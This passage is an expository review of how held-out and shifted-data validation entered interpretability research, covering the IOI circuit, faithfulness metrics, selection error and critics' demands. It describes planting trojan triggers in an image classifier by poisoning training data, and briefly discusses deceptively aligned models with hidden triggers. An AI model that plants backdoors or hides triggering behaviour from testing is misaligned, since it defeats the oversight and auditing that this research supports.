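# How held-out and out-of-distribution validation entered interpretability research

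## What it means to test an explanation on new data

Interpretability research studies how a trained neural network produces its outputs. A network gets its behaviour from training, which adjusts millions or billions of numerical parameters until the outputs are good. The people who train it can therefore measure what it does without knowing how it does it. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of the field that explains a network's behaviour in terms of its internal components and the computations they perform.

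An explanation of what part of a network does is a hypothesis. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) describe a three-step process in which researchers break the network into parts, form hypotheses about what each part does, and test them. If a test fails, they return to an earlier step. Researchers can also start from a concept the network might use and look for the component that corresponds to it.

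Researchers build an explanation from particular examples, called the discovery data, and the easiest way to test it is on those same examples. Held-out data come from the same source but were not used to build the explanation. Shifted data, also called out-of-distribution data, differ from the discovery data in some stated way, such as wording or topic. An explanation can pass a test on held-out data and still fail one on shifted data.

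### Indirect object identification in GPT-2 Small

GPT-2 Small is a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. Given a text, it assigns every possible next token (a word or a piece of one) a score called a logit. The higher the logit, the more probable the token. The model has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads, which are components that move information from one position in the text to another.

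Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, asked how this model completes prompts like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right next word is "Mary", the indirect object, and not "John", the subject, which already appears twice. They called this task indirect object identification (IOI) and generated their prompts from 15 templates, filling the slots from a list of 100 English first names and a short list of common places and objects. Each template comes in two versions, labeled by the order of the names, including the missing last word. A is the indirect object and B is the subject, so the prompt above is ABBA and "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" is BABA.

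Their main measure was the logit difference, the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one. It averaged 3.56 over 100,000 prompts, and the model preferred the right name 99.3% of the time. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), which needed prompts the model gets wrong, reports only 79.7% accuracy, presumably because it used different prompts, a stricter scoring rule, or both.

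### What four kinds of explanation claim

A circuit is a small subset of a network's components and connections that researchers claim carries out a given task. For IOI, Wang and colleagues proposed a circuit of 26 attention heads in seven classes. On their account, Duplicate Token Heads detect that a name has occurred before. S-Inhibition Heads ("S" for subject) use that signal at the end of the sentence to turn attention away from the repeated name. Name Mover Heads then copy the name that still draws attention, which is Mary. Of the other four classes, two give the model a second way to detect the repetition, one takes over when the main Name Movers fail, and one makes the right answer less likely. The circuit includes each head only at certain positions in the sentence, so it covers 1.1% of all head-position pairs.

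A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains to read a concept from a network's activations, the numbers the network computes between input and output. For example, a researcher could train a probe on the activations at the last word of an IOI prompt to identify which name occurs twice. If the probe succeeds, the researcher may claim that the activations contain this information, but not yet that the network uses it. In *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) list confusing correlation with causation as the typical pitfall of probing.

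A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate model that learns to rewrite activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. A researcher reads the texts on which a feature is active and describes it, for example as "a personal name that has already appeared". This description amounts to two claims: the feature is active wherever a repeated name occurs, and inactive elsewhere. Examples that activate the feature mostly test the second claim. The first can fail unnoticed, because a feature may be inactive on some instances of its concept when a different feature activates on them instead.

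A steering vector is a direction that a researcher adds to a model's activations to change its behaviour. For IOI, the researcher might take the average activations on prompts that repeat Mary, subtract the average on prompts that repeat John, and add the result while the model reads a new sentence that repeats John. If the answer flips from Mary to John, the researcher has evidence that the vector caused the change. How broadly they can make this claim depends on which sentences they tested.

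### Faithfulness always refers to a dataset

Each of these claims covers more inputs than the researcher looked at, so each needs a score and a dataset on which to compute it. For a probe the score may be accuracy, and for a steering vector the size of the change in behaviour. For a circuit it is faithfulness, which measures how closely the circuit alone reproduces the behaviour of the full model. Lan and colleagues write it as F_D(M, C), where M is the model, C the circuit and D the dataset. They leave the choice of metric open. With the logit difference as the metric, one common version is

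F_D(M, C) = (average logit difference of C over D) ÷ (average logit difference of M over D).

To run "the circuit alone", researchers leave the circuit's heads as they are and overwrite the output of every other head. Wang and colleagues used mean ablation, which replaces each of those outputs with its average over a reference set of prompts. Their reference prompts used the same templates but three unrelated names, so that no name was the right answer. On prompts from the 15 templates, the circuit scored 3.10 and the full model 3.56, a faithfulness ratio of 0.87. A ratio of 1 would mean that the two perform equally well on average, and a ratio above 1 that the circuit does better. A negative ratio would mean that the circuit, on average, scores the wrong name higher than the right one.

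The same circuit in the same model can score quite differently depending on how it is tested. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, remeasured the IOI circuit with small changes in method. When they ablated the connections outside the circuit instead of whole heads, at the positions the circuit specifies, the median score rose well above 100%. Calculating a percentage for each prompt and then averaging gave substantially higher scores than averaging first and then calculating a single percentage. Prompts in BABA order scored higher than prompts in ABBA order, and scores varied so widely between prompts that the circuit matched the model on average but not on many individual prompts. Comparing scores on two datasets therefore means little unless the method stays fixed, including the reference prompts used to compute the averages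 for ablation.

### Splitting the drop in two

Suppose a researcher computes faithfulness three times with one fixed method: on the discovery prompts, on held-out prompts from the same templates, and on shifted prompts. The total drop then splits into two parts:

F(discovery) − F(shifted) = [F(discovery) − F(held-out)] + [F(held-out) − F(shifted)].

The equation is true of any three numbers because the held-out score is subtracted once and added once. It is useful because it splits the drop in score into two parts. The left bracket measures the drop due to selection, which occurs because the researcher chose the explanation for doing well on the discovery prompts, and some of that success was luck. The right bracket measures the drop due to shift, which comes from changing the kind of prompt.

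In a hypothetical example, an explanation scores 0.92 on discovery data, 0.88 on held-out data and 0.55 on shifted data. Selection accounts for 0.04 of the drop and distribution shift for 0.33. Someone who skipped the held-out test would see only the total drop of 0.37 and might attribute it to overfitting, which is normally addressed by adding discovery prompts. Here, adding prompts could recover at most 0.04. Addressing the other 0.33 requires a narrower claim or a different circuit.

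Machine learning has a published precedent for this split, though for classifiers rather than explanations. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) rebuilt the test set of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, following the original procedure as closely as they could. Classifiers' accuracy was 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new test set. They divided the drop into an adaptivity gap (researchers had tuned their models on the old test set for years), a distribution gap (the new photographs differ slightly in kind) and a generalization gap (sampling error). With 10,000 photographs, sampling error was too small to matter. They separated the other two gaps indirectly. If overfitting to the old test set had caused most of the drop, later classifiers should have lost more accuracy, because they had more opportunity to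 overfit. They lost less, so Recht and colleagues attributed most of the drop to the distribution gap.

They needed that argument because nobody had kept back part of the original test set. An interpretability researcher who works with templates can generate a thousand held-out prompts in seconds, but one who works with natural text has to set held-out examples aside before the search begins. Either way, all three scores still have sampling error, and with a few dozen prompts a difference of 0.04 could easily be noise.

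### How selection alone misleads

The left bracket can be large even when an explanation captures no real effect. Suppose a researcher searches 1,000 candidate components, none of which has any true effect on the task, and measures each one's effect on 50 prompts. If the measurements have a standard deviation of 1 across prompts, each component's average has a standard error of 1/√50, or about 0.14. For a single component picked in advance, an average above 0.28 or below −0.28 would be significant at the usual 5% level.

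But the researcher reports the largest effect among the 1,000 candidates. The largest of 1,000 independent draws from a normal distribution is on average about 3.2 standard errors above the mean, so the winning component appears to have an effect of about 0.46. About 25 candidates will exceed 0.28 by chance, enough to assemble a plausible-looking circuit. Fresh prompts weren't used to choose the winning component, so its effect on 50 of them averages zero, with the same standard error of 0.14.

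Adding prompts shrinks the spurious effect faster than removing candidates does. With 200 prompts per candidate, the effect halves to 0.23. Cutting the candidates from 1,000 to the 144 attention heads of GPT-2 Small reduces it only to about 0.37, and searching through 10,000 SAE features raises it to about 0.54. Unlike these independent draws, measurements of real components are correlated, which makes the effective number of candidates smaller. Some components also have real effects, which selection then exaggerates. Besides components, researchers also select the layer for a probe, the strength of a steering vector and the cut-off for membership in a circuit, often on the same prompts.

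Neuroscientists use the terms circular analysis and "double dipping" for using the same data first to select and then to test. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* gives the example of a population of neurons that shows no overall change after a manipulation. When the experimenters then divide the neurons by baseline activity, those that started low seem to become more active. Noise alone would produce this pattern, because neurons that measured low by chance the first time will tend to measure higher the second. In *Breaking the circularity in circular analyses*, Bowman, Brooks and colleagues (2020) treat choosing an analysis window after looking at recordings of brain activity as a case of the multiple comparisons problem, which they consider a likely cause of poor replication. They also credit the practice with letting researchers find effects that earlier work gave them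 no reason to look for. Searching is similarly useful in interpretability, where it is often the only way to find a circuit, but it becomes harmful when researchers evaluate the circuit on the same data they used to select it.

### What fresh prompts from the same template cannot show

Testing on held-out prompts from the same template removes the selection error, but the result still depends on the template. If a researcher used only the ABBA order, the correct answer would always be the first name in the sentence. The circuit might find the name that isn't repeated, or it might simply copy the first name. Both explanations predict the same answer on every ABBA prompt, so no number of new ABBA prompts could distinguish them. A few BABA prompts would, because the correct answer there is the second name.

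Wang and colleagues used both orders, which rules out that shortcut. But any set of templates keeps something constant. In all 15 of theirs, the subject occurs twice and the indirect object once before the blank, so we cannot tell from their prompts alone how the circuit behaves when both names repeat (they tried such sentences on the model separately). As held-out prompts accumulate, the score settles on the average faithfulness over the templates, which excludes every sentence outside them.

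Mean ablation also makes the result depend on what the reference prompts have in common, which is harder to notice. As Miller and colleagues explain, averaging over these prompts erases the information that varies between them but preserves what they share. Every IOI template ends where a name should come next, so the heads outside the circuit still supply that information after ablation, and the circuit can get a full score without computing it. Miller and colleagues recommend zero ablation for researchers who want the circuit to include the mechanism that decides on a name. Zero ablation replaces the outputs of the outside components with zeros, which erases the shared information too. Testing on new prompts from the same templates would not reveal the circuit's reliance on this information, because those prompts share it as well.

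### Kinds of shift

To test whether an explanation depends on the template, a researcher has to change the template in one of several ways. The IOI examples below are illustrations.

| What changes | What it could look like for IOI |
|---|---|
| Wording | The same situation in another construction: "At the store where Mary met John, John passed a drink to" |
| Topic | Sentences about a trial or a laboratory in place of shops and drinks |
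| Task | A different problem that might use the same heads, such as continuing a list that repeats |
| Text source | Sentences from novels or web pages in which the pattern happens to occur |
| Model | GPT-2 Medium, or a second copy of GPT-2 Small with different random starting values |

A change of model raises a difficulty that the other four do not, because components in one network may have no obvious match in another. The IOI circuit, for example, is a list of particular heads, and a head's number within its layer is arbitrary, so the list has no meaning in a different network. In *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, Trott (2025) compares the single model a researcher studies to a sample and asks what population it represents. He proposes several ways two models could share a mechanism, including what the components do, where they sit and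 when in training they appear. He tested heads that attend to the immediately preceding token, using models of four sizes that differed within each size only in their random seed. The heads emerged at very similar points in training, but their positions agreed much less. A claim about what a head does may therefore hold in another model even if a claim about its position does not. In a preliminary look at GPT-2 Medium, Wang and colleagues again found a small set of heads that directly influenced the answer, but not all of them attended to the two names.

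Researchers need to check two things before counting a low score on shifted data against an explanation. The first is whether the full model can do the task on the new data. If its own logit difference is close to zero there, the denominator of F_D(M, C) is too, and the ratio can take almost any value. Miller and colleagues found individual prompts with scores in the tens of thousands of percent even on the original templates. The second is what the researcher claimed. A hypothetical score of 0.55 on reworded sentences would refute the claim that these 26 heads perform indirect object identification in GPT-2 Small, but not the much narrower claim that they do so on sentences from 15 templates.

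### Another problem with the same name

In the interpretability literature, "out-of-distribution" can also describe inputs or activations that a method has altered. Many methods delete part of an input, or overwrite part of the network's activations, and observe the output. The altered input or activations may be unlike anything that occurred in training, and the output may then change more because they are unusual than because the altered part was important.

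Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how much accuracy a classifier can lose because images with deleted pixels are unfamiliar. They replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet images with a constant value, and a classifier's accuracy fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. New classifiers trained from scratch on images altered the same way reached 63.53%. Most of the information had therefore survived the deletion, and the drop came largely from testing the original classifier on a kind of image absent from its training data. They proposed retraining before judging which pixels matter, but acknowledged the drawback that the retrained network is no longer the one whose behaviour the explanation described.

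Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, disagreed with part of this reasoning. They argued that when a fixed model's confidence falls after features are replaced, the replacement is unambiguously the cause. The problem they saw was that people expect an explanation to show what the model learned from data, but the explanation can also depend on accidents such as the random seed. For example, a classifier may learn the sentiment of single words without ever seeing the special mask token that the explanation method substitutes for a word. Its output for the mask, and therefore the explanation, then depends partly on the seed. Hase and colleagues proposed including inputs with deletions in training, which lowered accuracy by an average of 0.7 points over six datasets.

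Miller and colleagues note that ablating part of a circuit by replacing its activations with zeros or random noise can take a model far from its normal states. Wang and colleagues found that setting attention heads to zero gave noisy results, perhaps because later components rely on the heads' average output. Replacing activations with their averages, or with activations from other prompts, keeps the model closer to its normal states.

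The two problems can occur separately. Zeroing attention heads while running the model on the original IOI prompts puts the network into unfamiliar states, even though the prompts are familiar. Applying a probe trained on IOI templates to sentences from a novel changes nothing inside the network. Those sentences may be ordinary inputs for GPT-2 Small, but they are unlike the data used to train the probe.

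## What critics and surveys asked for, 2017 to 2023

From 2016 onwards, several researchers argued that interpretability papers accepted explanations on too little evidence. Lipton's *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016) objected that papers called models interpretable without defining the word. Doshi-Velez and Kim's *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (2017) classified the ways to evaluate an explanation. Leavitt and Morcos's *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) blamed an over-reliance on intuition for several misleading results. *Toward Transparent AI* (2022), by Räuker, Ho and colleagues, surveyed over 300 works and judged current practice largely unproductive. Its co-author Stephen Casper developed the survey's criticisms in a 2023 series of blog posts about what an engineer could do with an explanation.

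Their demands fall into five kinds.

| Demand | Lipton | Doshi-Velez and Kim | Leavitt and Morcos | Räuker and colleagues | Casper's posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usefulness on a real task | Partly: state an objective and show that the explanation meets it | Yes, for papers that claim to help with an application | Partly: check that explanations inform people | Yes: help engineers find and fix faults | Yes, the main demand |
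| Falsifiable hypotheses | In passing | Implied by one of their tests | Yes, the main demand | Yes | Yes, but not sufficient |
| Examples that are not hand-picked | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Held-out data | No | No | No | No | No |
| Shifted data | No | No | No | Yes, as a limit on claims and as a search for unseen failures | Yes, through synthesized inputs and planted faults |

These critics asked mostly for usefulness and, from 2020, for falsifiable hypotheses and examples chosen fairly. None of them asked researchers to test explanations on held-out data. Out-of-distribution data entered the discussion in 2022, mainly as inputs that make a network fail.

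Critics saw held-out data as the standard way to evaluate a model, but thought it inadequate even for that purpose. Räuker and colleagues warned that test sets can fail to reveal bad solutions, such as reliance on a bias in the data, and often reward them. In the 2018 *Communications of the ACM* version of *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton imagined a set of photographs in which the only orange objects are basketballs. A classifier could learn to label everything orange a basketball and still score well on held-out photographs. Critics who wanted interpretability to expose what test sets miss may not have thought of testing explanations on held-out data.

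A plain split would not have been enough to test explanations either. If a researcher claimed that a neuron in this classifier detects basketballs when it detects the colour orange, held-out photographs could not expose the mistake, but a photograph of a traffic cone would. Similarly, new ABBA prompts could not expose a circuit that copies the first name.

### Evidence that matches the claim

Lipton found that researchers wanted interpretability for different reasons, including trust, fairness and the discovery of causes. He asked them to define interpretability specifically whenever they made claims about it. He also asked them to state a clear objective for any explanation constructed after training and show evidence that the explanation achieves it. Otherwise, he warned, they may optimize for plausible but misleading explanations. He compared such explanations to institutions' claims that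 they base admissions decisions on virtues like "leadership", which often disguise discrimination.

Lipton discussed shifts in data as a reason for wanting explanations. He cited a model that predicted a lower risk of death from pneumonia for patients who also had asthma. The pattern was real because those patients received more aggressive treatment. But if a hospital used the model to decide whom to treat first, asthma patients would receive less treatment and the prediction would no longer be true. Lipton did not ask whether an explanation of the model would remain accurate after such a change. He came closest when he noted that saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an input that most affect the output, may look very different after a change to a single pixel.

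Doshi-Velez and Kim described three kinds of evaluation. In the most demanding kind, experts do a real task, such as diagnosing patients, and the researcher measures whether the explanation helps. Less demanding evaluations use lay people and a simplified task. In one of these, called forward simulation, a participant receives an explanation and an input and predicts the model's output. The least demanding evaluations involve no people and measure a proxy, such as how few features a model uses. Doshi-Velez and Kim considered proxies most appropriate once experiments with people had validated them.

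Doshi-Velez and Kim argued that the evaluation should match the claim. A paper that claims to help doctors should be tested with doctors, while a paper about optimizing a class of models can use a proxy. They did not apply this rule to the choice of inputs. They noted that new machine-learning methods should demonstrate generality on a variety of benchmarks, but their own classification covers only the people and the task, so a researcher could run forward simulation on the same inputs that produced the explanation.

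### Falsifiable hypotheses

Lipton mentioned falsifiability once, in a comment on the "right to explanation" in new European Union regulations. He wrote that such an explanation would need to rest on falsifiable propositions so that people could contest it. He left that sentence out of the corresponding paragraph in the 2018 version. Leavitt and Morcos made falsifiability their first and most important recommendation.

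They named two assumptions that researchers too often leave unverified: that a method reflects meaningful properties of the network, and that the examples in a paper represent the phenomenon they illustrate. To challenge the first, they reviewed experiments on saliency maps by Adebayo and colleagues (2018), who replaced a network's trained parameters with random ones and found that many saliency methods still produced nearly identical maps. Many maps also resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that outlines shapes without using the network. Because edges look important to people, the maps seemed right whether or not they described the network.

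Leavitt and Morcos then improved, in stages, a vague claim about feature-selective neurons, which respond mainly to one kind of thing, such as curves. The claim that these neurons are "the foundation" of a network's function is unfalsifiable, because nobody can say what would count against it. The claim that such neurons should exist is falsifiable but weak, since they could exist without mattering. A better version is that ablating them will lower the network's test accuracy. The strongest version is that ablating neurons selective for curves should lower accuracy on round objects in proportion to the neurons' selectivity. This version also includes a rival hypothesis that, if the network relies more on features spread across many neurons, removing a direction that represents curves (a weighted combination of neurons) should do more damage than removing single neurons.

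This hypothesis is precise, but Leavitt and Morcos did not specify which images a researcher should use to find the curve neurons. The outcome is accuracy on the classifier's test images, and using those same images to find the neurons would bring back the selection error. Leavitt and Morcos came closest to the question of new data when they reviewed experiments with people. They reported that Alqaraawi and colleagues (2020) found that saliency maps only weakly improved people's ability to predict a network's output on new images.

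Räuker and colleagues applied the demand to internal components. They argued that interpretability methods generate hypotheses, which researchers widely mistake for conclusions. Someone who synthesizes an image that excites a neuron and says "this looks like X" has only a hypothesis. A somewhat more rigorous researcher tests a prediction, for example that the neuron activates more reliably on inputs that contain X than on those without it. They wanted researchers to go further and show that the interpretation has a practical use, such as repairing a fault. They also asked for estimates of uncertainty from repeated trials, comparisons with random baselines or searches for cases where the interpretation fails.

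### Hand-picked examples

A neuron shown in a paper may be typical or the best of thousands, so Leavitt and Morcos asked researchers to show where their examples fall in the distribution of the quantity of interest. Räuker and colleagues proposed testing methods on randomly sampled tasks, or on tasks an adversary chose to be difficult, and stating explicitly where a method succeeds only in limited cases. Besides the accuracy of single papers, they worried that rewarding best cases may steer the field towards methods that can explain only simple processes.

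Casper extended the complaint to mechanistic interpretability. In their 2020 work on circuits in image classifiers, Olah and colleagues had picked neurons and connections that seemed to belong together and described how they worked. Casper objected that they had not corrected for the number of hypotheses they could have tested. He had a similar doubt about tasks, because researchers did not explain why they chose the ones they studied and might have reported only those that worked. He also thought that finding a subnetwork that performs a task is weak evidence on its own, since Ramanujan and colleagues (2020) had shown that researchers can make a network perform a task just by deleting the parameters that do not help. He still found the explanations in the papers he criticized fairly compelling, and he praised the ablation tests that Wang and colleagues ran on the IOI circuit.

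Casper asked for a correction for multiple tests, which addresses the same selection error as held-out data. With the correction, researchers need a larger effect on the discovery data before they accept it as real, but this only helps them decide whether there is an effect. Held-out data also give an unbiased estimate of the effect's size.

### Casper's case for useful tasks

Casper's argument starts from the lack of a ground truth. Nobody knows independently what a neuron or circuit does, so researchers can't check an explanation against a known answer. They often rely on intuition instead, inspecting their results and describing what these seem to mean. Casper objected that this treats hypotheses as conclusions and steers the field toward methods for explaining simple mechanisms, because those are the easiest for people to understand.

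Quantitative evaluation alone does not solve the problem. When each paper introduces its own metric, researchers can pick one that makes their technique look good. A metric can also be objective and test a falsifiable hypothesis, yet be irrelevant to anything an engineer wants to do. Casper criticized some of his own work for this, because he and his co-authors had compared ways of clustering neurons solely by proxy measures. He found the same weakness in all four NeurIPS 2021 papers with "interpretability" in the title.

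Some researchers score a method on the same quantity it optimizes. Casper argued that a good score then means little unless that quantity is exactly what the researchers care about. Held-out data would not fix this. For example, low reconstruction error on new text would show that a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction generalizes, but not that a person can interpret its features.

Casper illustrated the argument with a neuron in an image classifier. A researcher synthesizes an image that activates the neuron, sees that it looks like dogs, and hypothesizes that the neuron responds to dogs. The researcher then runs some photographs through the network and checks how the neuron responds. Casper still considered this evidence too weak and ad hoc, and accepted it as meaningful only after the researcher ablated the neuron and ran another experiment. He ranked a test on further inputs below an intervention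 on the network.

Casper concluded that benchmarks should measure whether interpretability tools help people or automated processes make novel predictions about how a network will handle certain inputs, control the network by editing its parameters, or replace it with a simpler reverse-engineered system. The prediction task comes close to a test on new data, but Casper did not specify which inputs to use or how they should relate to the inputs used to produce the explanation.

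Filan, who interviewed Casper about these posts on a podcast, defended basic research. He suggested that a science of what goes on inside networks could be valuable in its own right if society comes to rely on them. Casper did not dispute this, but he emphasized applications because powerful AI systems might arrive soon, most interpretability work in the AI safety community already aimed at basic understanding, and applications show more clearly whether the field is making progress. Filan also defended toy problems, which Casper had criticized harshly, saying that researchers may start with them to learn which kinds of structure make a network understandable. Casper agreed that networks designed for interpretability deserved more work.

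Räuker and colleagues had already granted that some exploratory work is clearly valuable and should continue. Casper's remaining condition was that researchers be honest about when they are exploring. The same condition seems right for validation. A researcher can reasonably publish a circuit without a held-out test if they present it as a hypothesis and neither they nor their readers later cite it as an established result.

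### Behaviour outside the dataset

Räuker and colleagues wrote that an interpretation is valid only on the distribution of data on which researchers tested it, and that extrapolating beyond that is risky. This is the most direct statement about shifted data in any of these texts. They cited Bolukbasi and colleagues (2021) on an interpretability illusion in the language model BERT. The rule limits claims but does not require a further test, since a researcher can also satisfy it by claiming less.

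Räuker and colleagues also asked for methods that discover behaviour nobody has seen yet, which a method tied to a dataset cannot do well. They gave the example of offensive speech, where no dataset contains every type of offensive sentence and nobody can write a function that identifies them all, but people can usually recognize offensiveness when they see it. A method that generated new sentences could therefore show people failures they had not thought to look for. Räuker and colleagues considered synthesizing adversarial examples, inputs designed to make a network fail, a particularly general way to do this.

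Casper made the stronger claim that only methods that synthesize inputs can give insight into how a network behaves on inputs outside a given dataset. These methods search for an input that produces a chosen output or activates a chosen neuron, so they can find inputs that nobody collected.

That is a good argument about finding unknown triggers, but too strong as a general statement. Researchers can build an explanation from one dataset and use it to make predictions about another. For instance, they can use the IOI circuit to predict how GPT-2 Small will complete a sentence from a novel, then check the prediction. Casper himself told Filan that mechanistic interpretability is one of two kinds of tool uniquely equipped to handle deceptive alignment. He described a deceptively aligned model as having triggers for bad behaviour that normal training and testing will not find.

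Synthesized inputs can also be hard to interpret. Borowski and colleagues (2020), whom Räuker and colleagues cite, found that natural images that strongly activate a neuron can help people predict its responses better than synthesized images do. A reader of Casper's posts argued, on the other side, that some neurons respond to similar natural images, and only synthesized images suggest that these neurons detect different features. The two points are compatible, and together they support using both kinds of image.

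### The trojan benchmark

In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) got around the missing ground truth by planting faults, called trojans, in a network. A trojan makes the network produce an unexpected output when the input contains a specific feature, the trigger. A tool passes the test if it helps people identify the trigger.

They planted 12 trojans in a ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, by tampering with a few images in the ImageNet training set and then training the model for two more passes over the set.

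| Type of trigger (four of each) | Share of images altered or relabelled | Success rate on validation images | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch: a small picture pasted at a random position | 1 in 3,000 | 92.0% to 98.0% | A smiley emoji makes any image a "bullfrog" |
| Style: the whole image redrawn in a certain texture | 1 in 3,000 | 82.0% to 100% | A piggy bank in the style of jellybeans becomes a "ruler" |
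| Natural feature: an object that already occurs in the photograph | About 1 in 1,500 | 30.8% to 42.8% | A fork makes any image a "cicada" |

For the patches and styles, Casper and colleagues inserted the trigger and changed the image's label to the target class. For the natural features, they only changed the labels of photographs that already contained the object. Half of the patch and style triggers work on any image, and the other half work only on images of one class. To teach the network these class-specific triggers, they also added them to images of other classes without changing the labels. The tampering lowered the network's accuracy on clean images by 2.9 percentage points, so someone using an ordinary test set would have noticed little.

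They drew the target classes at random from ImageNet's 1,000, which partly meets the demand for examples that are not hand-picked. They chose the triggers themselves, for visual variety and because the general public would recognize them.

Casper and colleagues first tested 16 saliency methods under ideal conditions. They gave each method images that already contained a patch trigger and measured how well the highlighted area matched the patch's position. Most of the methods struggled to beat an edge detector. A user without such images would have done even worse, because a saliency method can only highlight what is in the image.

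The main test covered nine methods that synthesize or compose inputs, and it did not assume that the user had any image with the trigger. Seven came from earlier work. TABOR tries to reconstruct a trojan's trigger directly. Four others are versions of feature visualization, which generates an image that strongly activates a chosen neuron. The sixth optimizes an adversarial patch, and the seventh does the same with an image generator, so that the patch looks more like a real object. Casper and colleagues added two variants of the seventh method. One trains the generator to produce many different patches, and the other, SNAFUE, looks for natural images that fool the network when pasted into a photograph. The researchers generated 100 images per trojan with each method and kept the 10 that scored best on the method's own objective.

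People then looked at these images and tried to identify the trigger in a multiple-choice test. Even the methods that did relatively well had an average success rate below 50%. TABOR and three of the four versions of feature visualization performed poorly. Among the seven existing methods, the patches from the image generator did best on average. Combining the output of all nine methods gave the best results overall.

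These scores are better evidence than a researcher's impression that an image "looks like" a fork, because the people taking the test could be wrong and often were. But the benchmark's new data are unusual in that the network was trained on the triggers, although the user's dataset lacks them. Casper and colleagues also note that trojans tend to be particularly strongly learned. Faults that arise by accident may be weaker and harder to find. The natural-feature trojans, which they consider perhaps the most realistic, worked least reliably. Casper and colleagues describe the benchmark as one source of evidence about a tool, not a sufficient measure of its value.

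The benchmark also evaluates methods rather than particular explanations. If a method reveals a third of the planted triggers, a user has some idea of how far to trust it, but still has to test any explanation it produces for a new network.

Casper and colleagues compared nine methods on the same 12 trojans and held none out. They chose the method with the best average among the first seven, built two variants of it, and tested the variants on those 12 trojans. Part of the chosen method's lead may therefore be luck with these triggers, and the variants may suit these triggers better than others. Testing on another dozen trojans, planted in advance and unused until the variants were final, would have shown how much of the advantage carried over to new ones.

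## Experiments that took explanations to new data

Räuker and colleagues warned that an interpretation is valid only on the data where researchers tested it. They cited *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, in which Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) looked for neurons with clear meanings in BERT, Google's 2018 language model, and found that the meanings changed with the text. Over the next five years, other researchers tested SAE features, simplified models, steering vectors and circuits on new data. Many of these explanations did worse there, though one much-studied circuit seemed to do better.

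### Labels for neurons and features

Researchers often label a neuron by running many sentences through a model and reading the ones that activate the neuron most. Bolukbasi and colleagues did this for BERT's final layer using Quora questions, Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset, a random sample of Wikipedia, and sentences from online novels. The Quora questions that most activated neuron 221 asked about the meaning of a song. In the question-answering passages, its top sentences opened with a date and reported an event. In the novels, its top sentences described someone taking an object out of a pocket, coat or briefcase. Each of these three sources suggested a clear label that the other two contradicted.

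To find out whether neuron 221 was typical, the researchers had annotators read sets of ten sentences without knowing whether a set held the sentences that most activated a neuron or a random sample. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the sets from neurons and in 14% of the random sets, so they were not simply imagining patterns. But each neuron showed an average of 2.5 different patterns across the four sources. Random directions in BERT's activation space produced patterns about as often as neurons did (82%), so a striking pattern is weak evidence that a neuron has a special role.

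This happened partly because the four datasets occupy separate regions of the activation space, where nearby sentences tend to resemble each other. The sentences furthest along a direction can therefore share a theme within each dataset, but the theme differs between datasets.

Bolukbasi and colleagues also made a measurement that did not depend on annotators. They sorted each source's sentences into five groups by a neuron's activation and checked whether the frequency of a given word rose or fell steadily from group to group. In any single source, 23% to 30% of neuron-word pairs passed, but only 1.9% passed in all four. Chance would produce about 1.7% in one source and practically none in all four, so some directions in BERT track the same word in all four sources. But only about one in fourteen of the pairs that passed in a given source passed in all four.

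Bolukbasi and colleagues recommended testing interpretations on several datasets. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) later argued that neurons which promote one particular next token may not be subject to the illusion, because their role is tied to that token in any context. As evidence, it reported that each neuron's top prompts came from at least two parts of the Pile, a large collection of text from many sources. This is a weaker test, since a neuron can behave consistently in two sources and differently in a third. The paper acknowledges that the illusion could still occur if a neuron activated most strongly only in specific contexts.

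SAE features also depend on the text the researcher chooses for training the SAE. In *SAEs are highly dataset dependent* (2024), an interim report, Kissane and colleagues studied the "refusal direction" in Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat, a direction in the model's activations that earlier work on chat models had linked to refusing harmful requests. An SAE trained on the model's activations on web text could not reconstruct this direction from a few interpretable features. The feature most related to refusal was coarse and steered the model less well than the direction itself. A second SAE, trained on activations on chat data, reconstructed the direction better and contained more relevant features for steering.

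Kissane and colleagues changed the SAE's training text and compared the resulting features. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes their result as a refusal feature that came from chat data and failed when the model read web text, which would be a different experiment. If a feature fails on new input, that is evidence against its label, whereas a missing feature shows only that this SAE doesn't represent the concept well.

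Two SAEs can also differ for reasons unrelated to their training text. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* reports a case in which SAEs with 131,000 features, trained on the same part of Llama 3 8B with the same data but different random seeds, shared only 30% of their features. Attributing a difference to the data therefore requires training SAEs with several seeds on each dataset.

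*Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* (2025) kept the sparse autoencoder (SAE) fixed and changed the input. It looked for features in Gemma 2 models that indicate whether a question is answerable, then applied them to questions from other domains. Probes did better than SAE features within a domain, and the SAE features transferred inconsistently to other domains.

### Simplified models

Researchers often replace part of a network with a simpler version and explain that version. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) tested whether the simpler version still behaves like the original on new kinds of input. They trained small two-layer transformers on strings of balanced brackets, such as ([])[], with 20 bracket types and up to 10 levels of nesting. To predict a closing bracket, the network has to find the most recent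 bracket still open. Its second attention layer does this by comparing vectors it computes for each position.

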